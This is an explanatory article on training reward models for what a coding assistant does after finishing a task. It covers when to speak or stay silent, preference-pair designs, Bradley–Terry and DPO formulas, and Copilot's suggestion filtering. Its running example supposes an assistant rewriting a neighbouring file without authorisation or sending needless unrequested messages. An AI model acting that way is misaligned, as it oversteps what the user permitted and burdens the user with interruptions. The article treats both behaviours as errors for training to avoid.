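# Training reward models for what an AI assistant does after a task is finished

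## What an assistant can do once the task is done, and how preferences become a reward

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. Its post-completion behaviour is whatever it says, does or refrains from doing after it finishes a task. Developers shape this behaviour largely with reward models, which score what an assistant does. They train a reward model on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to train the assistant. There is no settled research field called "post-completion", so much of the evidence comes from work on a closely related question, when an assistant should speak up in the middle of a task.

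Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test (a test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should). The assistant edits the code and the test passes. It can now report the fix in a line and stop. It can offer to write another test for a case that the existing one misses. It can rewrite a neighbouring file that has a similar flaw, without being asked. Or it can stop for now and message the user the next morning, perhaps because a colleague's overnight change has broken the same test again.

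All of these follow the same successful repair, so checking whether the assistant fixed the test cannot distinguish them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, treat task success and interaction quality as separate outcomes, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still pester the user with needless confirmations or unwanted contact.

The morning message is already technically possible. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, list products such as Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines and Jules Scheduled Tasks, which start a coding agent on a schedule or after some event in the code, without a new request from the user. They reviewed the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found none that meaningfully considers how disruptive an interruption would be or has silence as an explicit option.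 Documentation is a weak guide to what companies do internally, but it suggests that coding agents gained the ability to start work unprompted before they gained much judgement about when to use it.

Even knowing when a task is finished can be hard. In an experiment in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until a coding agent's own test first passed, then asked the agent whether it would submit its work now. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases. When it carried on, its code already passed hidden tests 61–72% of the time. In the remaining cases the code was still wrong, so some of the extra checking was reasonable. This evidence comes from just before the end of a task, because the agent had not yet submitted anything. The example of the failing test assumes the easy case, where the request has clearly been fulfilled.

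### Four decisions

The example combines four decisions. The assistant first decides whether to intervene or stay silent, where an intervention is any message, offer or action that the user did not request. If it intervenes, it also decides when to do so, such as this evening or tomorrow at nine, what the intervention should contain, such as a further test or a warning, and whether to ask before acting.

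*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, combines these decisions in one formal object. At every step the system selects a mode, some content and a means of delivery. The mode is to stay silent, ask, assist (with information or a draft that the user can reject) or act (by using tools or changing something outside the conversation). Timing is not a separate choice, because the first intervention happens at the first step where the mode is not silence. In the example, offering a further test is asking, rewriting the file is acting, and sending the morning message is assisting after a night of silence.

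Whether something counts as an intervention depends on what the user asked for. If the user had set a reminder for nine o'clock, the morning message would be part of the task, even though the assistant would speak first.

Silence in this scheme is a choice for the present moment, and it leaves later intervention open. Tang and colleagues compare the best available intervention with silence by the difference

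Δ = max Q(intervention) − Q(silence)

where Q is the expected value of taking an option now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The assistant should intervene only if Δ is above zero. Take some made-up numbers. An offer to write another test is worth 2 this evening, when the user is about to leave, and 3 tomorrow, when the user is back at the same code. The offer is a good one on both days. But Q(silence) this evening already includes the 3 available tomorrow (leaving aside any discount for delay), so Δ is −1 and the assistant should wait.

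Permission works differently from the other considerations. Tang and colleagues remove unauthorised actions from the set of options, so even a large benefit cannot make up for a lack of authorisation. On that view, if the user never authorised the rewrite of the neighbouring file, it is an overeager action and is ruled out however good the new code is. The assistant can still ask whether to rewrite the file.

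The four decisions are easier to describe separately than to score separately. If two assistants are equally sure that the user needs help but only one has a good suggestion, only that one should speak. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) scores the decision to intervene jointly with the wording, on the grounds that a hint is useful only at a moment that needs one. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) divides a continuous record of a person's activity into candidate moments, at each of which the assistant either intervenes or stays silent. This turns the question of when to intervene into a series of decisions about whether to intervene, which are simpler to label one at a time. Both papers study help during an activity, so their methods apply here more than their findings do.

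*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a user study in which a hidden operator played the assistant. When a participant muttered "whatever that means" while reading, the operator asked whether they wanted a clarification. The participant answered, "No, I don't need help. Thank you for asking." The question still interrupted the reading, but it was less disruptive than immediately giving an unwanted explanation would have been. This incident also happened during an activity, not after it was finished.

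People also differ in what they want, and the same person wants different things in different settings. According to *Hedwig* (2026), a design study of coding agents, when developers want an agent to involve them can vary with the task, the risk and the stage of the work, and some of these preferences are hard boundaries while others are looser guidelines. Li and colleagues built a benchmark with four simulated users, modelled on television characters, and gave each 14 kinds of preference. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference, the character wanted one thing at work and another in private life. Scripted characters give no estimate for real users, but a real user may similarly welcome an unprompted message about a work repository and resent one about a hobby project. Any score for post-completion behaviour therefore has to take the situation as an input.

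### From preferences to scores

Bui and Evangelopoulos try to write the right behaviour down directly as a rule. Following principles that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out in 1999, they say the assistant should pick the option with the greatest expected usefulness to the developer, minus the harm of breaking the developer's concentration. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because neither quantity can be read from a log file. Comparing answers can avoid this problem, because people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one, as Nathan Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book.

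The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two options for the same situation and a label for the one that someone preferred. In the example, the situation x is the conversation so far, the code and the passing test. Option a is to stop, and option b is to offer a further test. Lambert points out that the preferred option was only better than the alternative shown, and both may have been poor.

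The usual way to get from such labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a positive strength and sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, some rearranging gives

P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))))

When the two scores are equal, each option is equally likely to be preferred, and a larger gap moves the probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose 100 people look at the repaired test and 80 of them would rather the assistant stopped than offered another test. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives exp(−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))) = 1/4, so the two scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

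Only the difference between the scores has meaning, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit these answers exactly as well as 11.39 and 10. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the situation to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. Pairs that only compare one offer with another therefore leave the value of silence undetermined.

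A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator preferred a, the training loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For the 100 answers, the average loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both options equally. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of stopping. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.65, because the model does slightly better on the 80 people who wanted the assistant to stop but much worse on the 20 who wanted the offer. Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one situation, so a reward model mostly has to generalise from single labels on many different situations.

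The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each option has one underlying strength and that observed choices reflect it noisily, as if everyone leaned towards stopping and those 20 people happened to answer otherwise that day. But the 20 may be people who always want the offer. The fitted gap would be the same, yet the right behaviour would be quite different, because an assistant could then serve both groups by learning which kind of user it had.

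### From scores to behaviour

The policy is the model whose behaviour developers want to change, here the coding assistant. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a large set of situations, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle then repeats. If stopping after repairing the test scores higher than offering more work, the assistant gradually stops more often. The training objective is the average of r(x,y) over the policy's own responses y, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the policy for drifting away from the model that training started from. This penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy may shift towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or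 collapse into repeating a single response.

The number β matters a good deal for a choice like stopping or offering. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model. Say that model stops and offers equally often, and the scores differ by ln 4. With β at 1, the trained assistant stops four times as often as it offers, which matches the 80 people and the 20. With β at 0.1 the ratio is four to the tenth power, roughly a million to one. The assistant then practically never offers, although one person in five wanted it to. The reward model has made no error here. Training that runs all the way to the optimum turns a majority preference into a near-universal habit, and only the penalty holds it back.

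Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They ran the formula above backwards: if the best policy follows from the scores, then a policy implies scores, namely β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the situation. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the policy directly:

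loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β ln(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)))

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred option relative to the other one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. The policy does not have to generate anything during training. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in several comparisons, but that developers widely use the direct method because it is much simpler. Lambert also reports that the probability of both options can fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that researchers do not fully understand where the lost probability goes. Training the coding assistant on pairs of "stop" and "offer" might therefore, in principle, make some unlabelled behaviour more likely, such as rewriting the neighbouring file.

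### Post-Completion Learning is a different problem

*Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a model to continue writing after its answer ends. The model first produces its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then an assessment of its own work and a prediction of the reward it will earn. In use, generation stops at the marker, so the self-assessment requires no extra compute and users don't see it.

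During training, the model is rewarded for answering correctly, for including all the required parts, and for consistency, which means predicting its reward accurately. The researchers also gave it worked examples of self-assessment from a stronger model, including examples with wrong answers if the assessment correctly marked them wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy across three models was 67.9%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Without the consistency reward it was 66.1%, so learning to predict the reward accounts for a fair part of the gain. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the average advantage was about one point, and the smallest model gained nothing. A later method, called "post-thinking" in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), also trains a model to judge its own answer after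 writing it.

These methods concern whether an answer is right, which a program can check against a known solution. The text after the answer never reaches a user, so it cannot interrupt anyone. Fei and colleagues tested mathematical and logical reasoning and left dialogue for future work. A coding assistant trained with their method might judge better whether its repair was correct, but it would still have to choose whether to stop, offer another test, rewrite the neighbouring file or message the user in the morning.

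## Why labels are scarce after completion, and what each kind of preference pair shows

To train a reward model on that choice, developers need finished tasks, at least two possible next actions for each task, and someone's judgement of which action is better. These labels are scarce, partly because of how developers collect preference data and partly because of what people do after an assistant finishes.

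### What the common datasets compare

A preference pair can hold any two options, but annotators nearly always compare two replies to a request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as the typical sample, and descriptions of individual datasets match. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, consists of conversations that end in two candidate assistant turns, one chosen and one rejected, according to *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). For the 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had two different models answer prompts from shared chat logs, then asked three to five annotators per sample to compare the answers to the last turn only. LMArena (2025), which runs a public site for comparing models, released about 140,000 conversations in which people voted between two replies. According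 to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), RLHFlow combines eight open datasets, with about 796,000 samples covering general conversation, Reddit answers, safety and reasoning problems. None of these descriptions mentions an annotator weighing an unrequested message against no message at all.

Some datasets let people reject both replies. HelpSteer3's annotators could answer "Neither response is valid", but Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed every sample in which any annotator did so. LMArena keeps "both bad" as an outcome, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged version of the votes, gives it the same value as a loss. Rejecting both replies is different from preferring no reply. An offer to write another test can be valid even when the user wishes the assistant had stopped.

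Ordinary replies also happen to contain some post-completion behaviour, because many end with an offer. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model plays the users, Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with an offer, and the lowest rate for any assistant was 21.4%. When only one reply in a pair has a closing offer, the label partly reflects that offer, but it also reflects correctness, length and tone, because the annotator gives one overall verdict.

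Longer conversations would bring the data closer to the end of a task, but *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that few open preference datasets contain them. In LMArena's data, around 70% of votes are on the first exchange of a session. When a session continues, it does so with the user's next request, so the assistant never has to decide whether to speak.

### Silence and departure leave little to label

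Product interfaces attach rating buttons to text, so when the assistant stays silent, a user who is glad it stopped has nothing to click. Logs can also omit the times when a system did nothing. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Twitter to decide whether to send phone notifications. The data listed every notification sent and whether the user opened it, but not the times when the earlier system had chosen not to send one.

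Users rarely rate even the text they do get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 prompts in some 6,300 conversations, and clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 responses, or 0.6%. The researchers found more feedback by having a language model classify each prompt's sentiment toward the previous response. The model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of prompts, and its labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the cases checked.

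This method cannot label the last response in a conversation, because no prompt follows it. If each prompt received one response, this excludes around 6,300 of the 36,000 responses, or about one in six. About a third of the conversations had only one prompt, so the method yields no labels for them. The task is most likely to be finished after the last response, so the excluded responses are the ones that matter most for post-completion behaviour.

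A user's departure is hard to interpret by itself. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' reactions, instructs its labelling model to treat silence or moving on as no clear verdict. In *UXBench Pro*, the assistant that made the most closing offers had both the most satisfied exits (152) and the most abandonments (47). The researchers caution that this result may partly reflect when their simulated users stop. Still, satisfied exits and abandonments would look the same in a log that records only that the user left.

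Users' written reactions can also be ambiguous. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), annotators marked one user's message, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", as both praise and complaint. *Feedback by Design* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that only a minority of user turns contain explicit corrections, and that thumbs ratings and short replies are sparse and noisy.

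Some of the harm from a bad interruption also comes later. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who receive irrelevant notifications may switch them all off, uninstall the app or learn to ignore them. A system optimized only for the immediate response will always send a notification, because one that isn't sent can't be opened. In a live experiment on Twitter, their system, which modelled later effects, sent fewer notifications than the existing one and got a higher open rate with the same level of engagement. Twitter's notifications exist to bring people back to Twitter, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coding assistant, but the delay probably does. A user who ignores a needless offer tonight may mute the assistant next week, and a label collected tonight won't record that.

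### Why pairs of messages cannot rank silence

Suppose developers nevertheless collect many judgements of what to say after a repair, all comparing one message with another. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the situation x to both scores doesn't change any predicted preference, because it cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues call this a "well-known under-specification issue" and prove that the shifted scores lead to the same optimal policy. The shift is harmless as long as every option receives it. But if no pair includes silence, developers can add c(x) to the scores for messages and leave the score for silence unchanged. The scores then fit the labels just as well, but the best policy changes.

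According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the scores of two options are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. In the data described, comparisons connect the messages to each other but not to silence, so the scores can't show whether a message is better than silence. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits the underlying result to Ford in 1957.

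To see how much can depend on the missing connection, let message A offer a test for the case that the existing one misses, and let message B offer to rewrite the neighbouring file. Of 100 people, 80 prefer A, so the gap between the scores is again about 1.39. With the score of silence set at 0, two of the many possible solutions are:

| | A | B | Silence | How often the trained assistant stays silent |
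|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 10% |
| Solution 2 | −1 | −2.39 | 0 | 69% |

The last column uses the optimal-policy formula with β = 1 and a starting model that picks each of the three options equally often. Both rows fit the 80/20 split exactly. More pairs of messages would measure the gap of 1.39 more precisely, but they wouldn't help choose between the rows.

Now suppose 100 people choose between receiving A and receiving nothing, and 30 choose A. If silence scores 0, A scores ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and B, which is 1.39 lower, scores about −2.23. The 95% interval for A's score runs from about −1.27 to −0.42, so 100 answers are enough to be fairly sure that most people would rather receive nothing than A, the better of the two messages.

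Nobody had to compare B with silence to place it, which saves a lot of labelling. But the placement depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right. The model predicts that about 10 people in 100 would choose B over silence. If 25 in 100 chose B in a third round of questions, then one score per option would be too simple a description, perhaps because people who want B differ from those who want A.

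The constant c(x) can also differ between situations. Learning that people prefer silence to A on a Friday evening does not set the zero level for a Monday morning. A reward model therefore needs comparisons with silence across many kinds of situation, though one or two in each may be enough. Without them, the model still outputs a number for an empty reply, as it does for any input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that values away from the labelled data are learned rather than observed, and that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

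LMArena has the same freedom to choose where to set its scale when it ranks models, and it fixes the scale by always giving Mixtral 8x7B a score of 1114. This makes scores comparable from month to month, but it doesn't indicate whether Mixtral's answers are worth reading. Giving silence an arbitrary score would be equally uninformative.

### Adding "none of these" to the question

Developers can also offer the rejection inside the comparison. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an "outside option", with which the annotator rejects every response shown, and fix its reward at 0. The probability of choosing response i out of J responses is then

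exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

where the 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option. A response with R above 0 is acceptable, in the sense that people choose it over rejection more often than not. With the scores from the example, this formula predicts that out of 100 people 28 would choose A, 7 would choose B and 65 would choose silence. One three-way question thus measures both gaps.

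Rho and Lee developed this for a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 32 candidates instead of 1, the ordinary method picked an unacceptable response more than twice as often. Refusing to answer unless a candidate cleared the threshold cut such cases by 70%. An assistant that drafts 32 possible offers after a repair and sends the best one runs a similar risk, because all 32 may be unwanted. One difference is that people who reject an answer to their own question generally still want an answer.

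Silence may be by far the most common choice in such data, but Rho and Lee warn against balancing the classes before training. If developers resample the answers of the 100 people who chose between A and silence until half are for A, the estimated score of A moves from −0.85 to 0. This removes the finding that most people prefer silence. Developers who know the original proportions can in principle subtract the error.

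The formula has a weakness: it treats the options as unrelated. If annotators saw ten rewordings of A, each with a score of −0.85, the predicted share for silence would fall to 19%. But someone who wants no offer is unlikely to choose one just because it comes in ten versions. Annotators should therefore see options that differ in substance.

Absolute judgements are another way to set the zero point of the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has annotators mark whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds. It proves that, if rewards follow a normal distribution, the two answers determine both the average reward and its spread, which pairwise labels alone cannot do. For example, the lower threshold could be "better than nothing", with a value of 0, and the higher "clearly worth the interruption", with a value of 1. If 30% of people place an offer above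 the lower threshold and 10% above the higher one, the average is about −0.7 and the standard deviation 1.3. If 25% place it above the higher one instead, the average is −3.5 and the standard deviation 6.7. In both cases 70% would rather have silence, but in the second a sizeable minority wants the offer badly, so an assistant would gain much more from finding out who they are.

### Four kinds of pair

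A comparison can vary the content, the decision to speak, the moment or the whole course of events.

| Pair | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages at one moment | Which content or wording people prefer | Whether either beats silence, and whether another moment is better | Low, because existing annotation methods suffice |
| A message against silence | Whether the message is worth sending now | Whether a different message or moment would be better | Annotators need to know the user's situation and what silence means |
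| One message at two moments | Which moment suits the message | Whether to send it at all | A record of what happened between the two moments |
| Two whole interactions | Which overall conduct people prefer | Which decision made the difference | A great deal of reading for one label |

The cost is low only in relative terms. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for human preference data. But developers already have the tools for comparing two messages, and outside annotators can often read the code and tell which of two offers is more useful.

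Outside annotators are less reliable when a pair compares sending a message with staying silent, because they have to guess whether a stranger wanted to be left alone. Earlier work has included abstention in preference pairs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) generated candidate answers to 100 legal questions, each with six different sets of retrieved documents, and obtained 1,220 usable pairs. When the documents could not answer the question, an abstention always ranked above an attempted answer. That rule made labelling easy, because whether a document contains an answer is a matter of fact. No such rule is available for a message about a neighbouring file, because whether the user wants to hear about it depends on the user.

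When a developer compares sending a message in the evening with sending it the next morning, the two times are different situations, so c(x) does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can avoid this by treating both options as plans made when the task ends, "send this tonight" and "send this at nine tomorrow", so that the scores share one situation. However, the person judging the plans may already know what happened overnight, which the assistant did not know when the task ended.

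Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, isolated timing by keeping the text of each message fixed and asking people where in a group chat it belonged. Their evidence comes from the middle of conversations. Participants could also answer that a message should not appear anywhere. Comparing two moments would miss this, because someone can prefer a message at nine o'clock to one at midnight and want neither. Participants gave that answer in 44 of 1,091 judgements. The rate is low at least partly because they had written the messages themselves to help the group, so it doesn't show how often people would reject an assistant's own ideas. Each participant received a $35 gift card for a 90-minute session, or roughly $3 a judgement before other costs.

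A preference pair made of two whole interactions comes closest to what a user experiences. Suppose that in one interaction the assistant makes a needless offer in the evening and sends a valuable warning in the morning, while in the other it does neither. If people prefer the second, the label shows that the offer did more harm than the warning did good, but a reward model needs many other combinations to learn that the offer was at fault. Labelers also have more to read, when an average HelpSteer3 sample already has about 2,600 characters of context and two replies of 1,700 characters each for a single turn. *UXBench Pro* found a small loss of precision too. Its simulated judgements separated every pair of assistants when they concerned single turns, and 95.2% of pairs when they concerned whole conversations.

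Even comparisons of complete interactions do not fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that if people compare courses of events by their expected reward, their choices do not reveal how widely the reward varies around that average. They could rate a morning message that is always slightly annoying the same as one that is usually fine but occasionally infuriating.

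No single design is enough, and their costs suggest using each for a different purpose. Cheap pairs of messages can teach a reward model about content, a smaller number of comparisons with silence can set the zero point of the reward in many situations, and judgements between two moments can refine the timing. Whole interactions are probably too expensive to supply most of the training data, but they can show whether the other labels together produce behaviour that people like.

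### What silence leaves open

A comparison with silence is clear only if "silence" is clearly defined. Suppose the user has gone home after the repair, and a colleague's change will arrive overnight with a 40% chance of breaking the test again. Using invented numbers, the assistant's warning the user tonight is worth 1. A message tomorrow is worth 4 if the test has broken and −1 if it hasn't, because it then interrupts the user needlessly. Saying nothing at all is worth 0.

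If the assistant had to send tomorrow's message whether or not the test broke, the message's expected value would be 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, the same as a warning tonight. But the assistant can check the test in the morning and write only if it has broken, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6. The extra 0.6 is the option value of waiting, which comes entirely from being able to send nothing if the test hasn't broken.

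A warning tonight scores 1 point higher than permanent silence and 0.6 lower than waiting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who think the assistant will never return to the subject should choose the warning 73% of the time, and those who expect it to check in the morning should choose it 35% of the time. If annotators aren't told which is true and half assume each, about 54% choose the warning. This looks like near-indifference, but the annotators all have the same clear preferences and disagree only about what the assistant will do next.

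Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, analyse this kind of problem in general. When people compare two unfinished courses of events, they judge what has happened so far and also what they expect to follow. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. A person who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer that it go left, while a person who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer the other direction. Both want the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model the score of an unfinished course of events as

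r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward at each step and V is the value that the person expects after the last state shown. In simulations, fitting both parts recovered the right reward even when the simulated person had false beliefs. Fitting r alone to such choices does not generally recover it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice, and its title describes a possible error here. Annotators might prefer silence tonight because they expect a useful message in the morning. A reward model that doesn't represent that expectation could learn that silence is good in itself, and an assistant trained on it would stay silent in the morning too.

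Part of the remedy is to word the question better. Annotators can be told that the assistant will not raise the subject again, or that it will check the test at nine and write only if it has failed. They should also know whether the user can come back and ask. With the first wording, annotators compare a message with permanent silence; with the second, they compare it with waiting, which is the comparison needed for an assistant that can return. But the value of waiting depends on how well the assistant will behave later, so labels collected for a clumsy assistant may undervalue silence for a better one.

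Some systems decide repeatedly whether to speak. In *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026), the assistant checks the user's activity at regular steps, chooses whether to interact or stay silent, and derives a label for each step from the user's feedback. The paper studies users in the middle of their activities. An assistant that checked every ten minutes from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. would make 90 such decisions. A "silent" label at 6:10 p.m. means that this was a bad time to speak, and a developer who treated it as a rejection of the message would lose the chance to send it at 9 a.m.

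Language models rarely consider waiting to speak. In the group chats that Wang, Yu and colleagues studied, models argued only that the message was relevant at that point in 92.8% of their justifications for speaking, and explicitly considered a later moment in 0.14%.

### Separating timing from length and content

Late messages tend to differ from early ones in other ways. By the morning more has happened, so the assistant has more to report and its message is longer. Suppose the score depends on two effects, τ for being late and λ for being long:

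r = τ × late + λ × long

where "late" and "long" are each 1 or 0. If every late message in the data is also long and every early one short, each pair has a gap of τ + λ. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the late, long message, which makes the sum about 0.85. Perhaps people like late messages and don't care about length (0.85 and 0), or the reverse (0 and 0.85). They might also like late messages a great deal and dislike length (1.39 and −0.53). The fit is identical, and collecting a million more pairs of the same kind would not help. An assistant trained on the wrong solution might pad its evening messages, or delay a short warning that should have gone out at once.

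Length is a realistic worry because Lambert lists annotators' preference for longer answers among the known biases. LMArena records the length and formatting of every reply to separate the influence of style from the strength of the models. This correction works only if length varies among messages sent at the same moment.

The solution is to cross the two factors, writing a short and a long version of the message and presenting each at both moments. With the early, short message as the zero point, the comparisons might come out as follows:

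| Compared with early and short | Preferred by | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and short | 80 of 100 | 1.39 | τ |
| Early and long | 37 of 100 | −0.53 | λ |
| Late and long | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | τ + λ |

The last row is a check on whether the two effects are independent, since it adds nothing if they are. If 85 people had preferred the late, long message, its score would have been 1.73, about 0.88 more than the sum of the separate effects. That would mean length bothers people in the evening but not in the morning, and the reward model would need an extra term for the combination. Researchers should also vary which option annotators see first. When comparing two moments, they might naturally show the earlier one first every time, which would confound timing with position on the screen.

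Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations in a fully crossed design. With two levels each, timing, length, content and whether the assistant asks before acting make 16 combinations. If the effects add up, five of these are enough to estimate them: a baseline and four that each change one factor. Detecting interactions between factors takes more combinations.

Some combinations of message and timing cannot exist. For example, the assistant can't report on Monday evening that a test broke later that night. Researchers can still compare morning messages with and without the news, and they can compare sending times for a message that would make sense at either time, such as an offer to run another test. Usage logs lack many more combinations, because the assistant's own rules determined which messages users saw and when.

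## Learning from suggestions that users accept or ignore

The logs of code completion tools share this flaw, but they are the best documented source of labels on when to intervene. A completion tool shows suggested code in grey at the programmer's cursor. The programmer presses the tab key to accept it, or keeps typing and the suggestion disappears. Either response provides a label within seconds, and the label compares showing a message with showing nothing, which ordinary preference datasets rarely do. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, point out that one can read an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. All of this evidence was collected in the middle of a task, so the methods are more applicable to finished tasks than the numerical results are.

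### The threshold for interrupting

The reasoning behind these tools is older than language models. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and draft an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user does or doesn't want the service. Let g be what acting gains over doing nothing when the user wants help, and c what it loses when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting is the better choice when

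p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (g + c)

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user lets the coding assistant add tests without asking. Writing another test after the repair gains 6 if the user wants one and loses 6 if not, so it beats silence when p is above 50%. Asking "Shall I write another test?" gains only 4 if the user wants one, because they have to answer, but loses only 1 if they don't. Asking therefore beats silence when p is above 1/5, or 20%. Compared with asking, writing the test gains 2 more if the user wants it and loses 5 more if not, so it is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. The assistant should stay silent below 20%, ask between 20% and 71%, and write the test above that.

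These thresholds depend on the situation. Someone concentrating on other work loses more from a needless question. If that loss rises from 1 to 4, the threshold for asking rises from 20% to 50%. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

LookOut also learned from its users without asking them to rate anything. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading an email, the program stored that email as a case where the user wanted help. It could also record how long people read before they opened the calendar. Horvitz found that they spent more time on longer emails, up to a point, and had LookOut delay its offers to match.

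### Predicting acceptance from Copilot's logs

Mozannar and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2024, applied the same reasoning to GitHub Copilot as it worked in August 2022. They measured value in the programmer's time. A suggestion costs time to wait for and to check. If the programmer accepts it, some editing may follow, and if not, the programmer has to write the code anyway. The time that showing a suggestion saves is

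δ = time to write the code without it − expected time with it on screen − waiting time

Assuming that a rejected suggestion leaves the writing time unchanged, δ is positive when the probability of acceptance exceeds

P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 4 seconds to check, and the code takes 30 seconds to write by hand but 10 seconds to fix up after accepting the suggestion. Then P* is 5/20, so Copilot should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

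In practice, the researchers couldn't estimate these times. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion. They instead predicted only acceptance, since a suggestion is more likely to save time if the programmer is more likely to accept it. They had two weeks of data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, about one in five.

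The filter works in two stages, because generating a suggestion that nobody will see wastes computing power. Whenever the programmer pauses, a first model uses only the code and the recent session to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. If the programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, that may be enough to decide. If the first model is too uncertain, Copilot generates a suggestion, and a second model uses it to decide whether to show it. The second model is considerably better at telling acceptances from rejections.

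The researchers tested the filter on past data, where they already knew what programmers had done with each suggestion. It could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and could avoid generating 12.9% of the suggestions. Hiding a quarter of the suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time, because programmers rejected that share of all suggestions in the test data. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 1.3 that programmers accepted, or about 6% of all acceptances.

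A stricter setting hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. They had accepted the other 8.7%, so this setting loses 4.6 acceptances per 100 suggestions, a fifth of the total. The acceptance rate of the remaining suggestions would be about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6% and expect it to be too high; their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. A filter can therefore raise the acceptance rate a great deal while creating many missed needs, moments when the tool is silent though the user wanted help.

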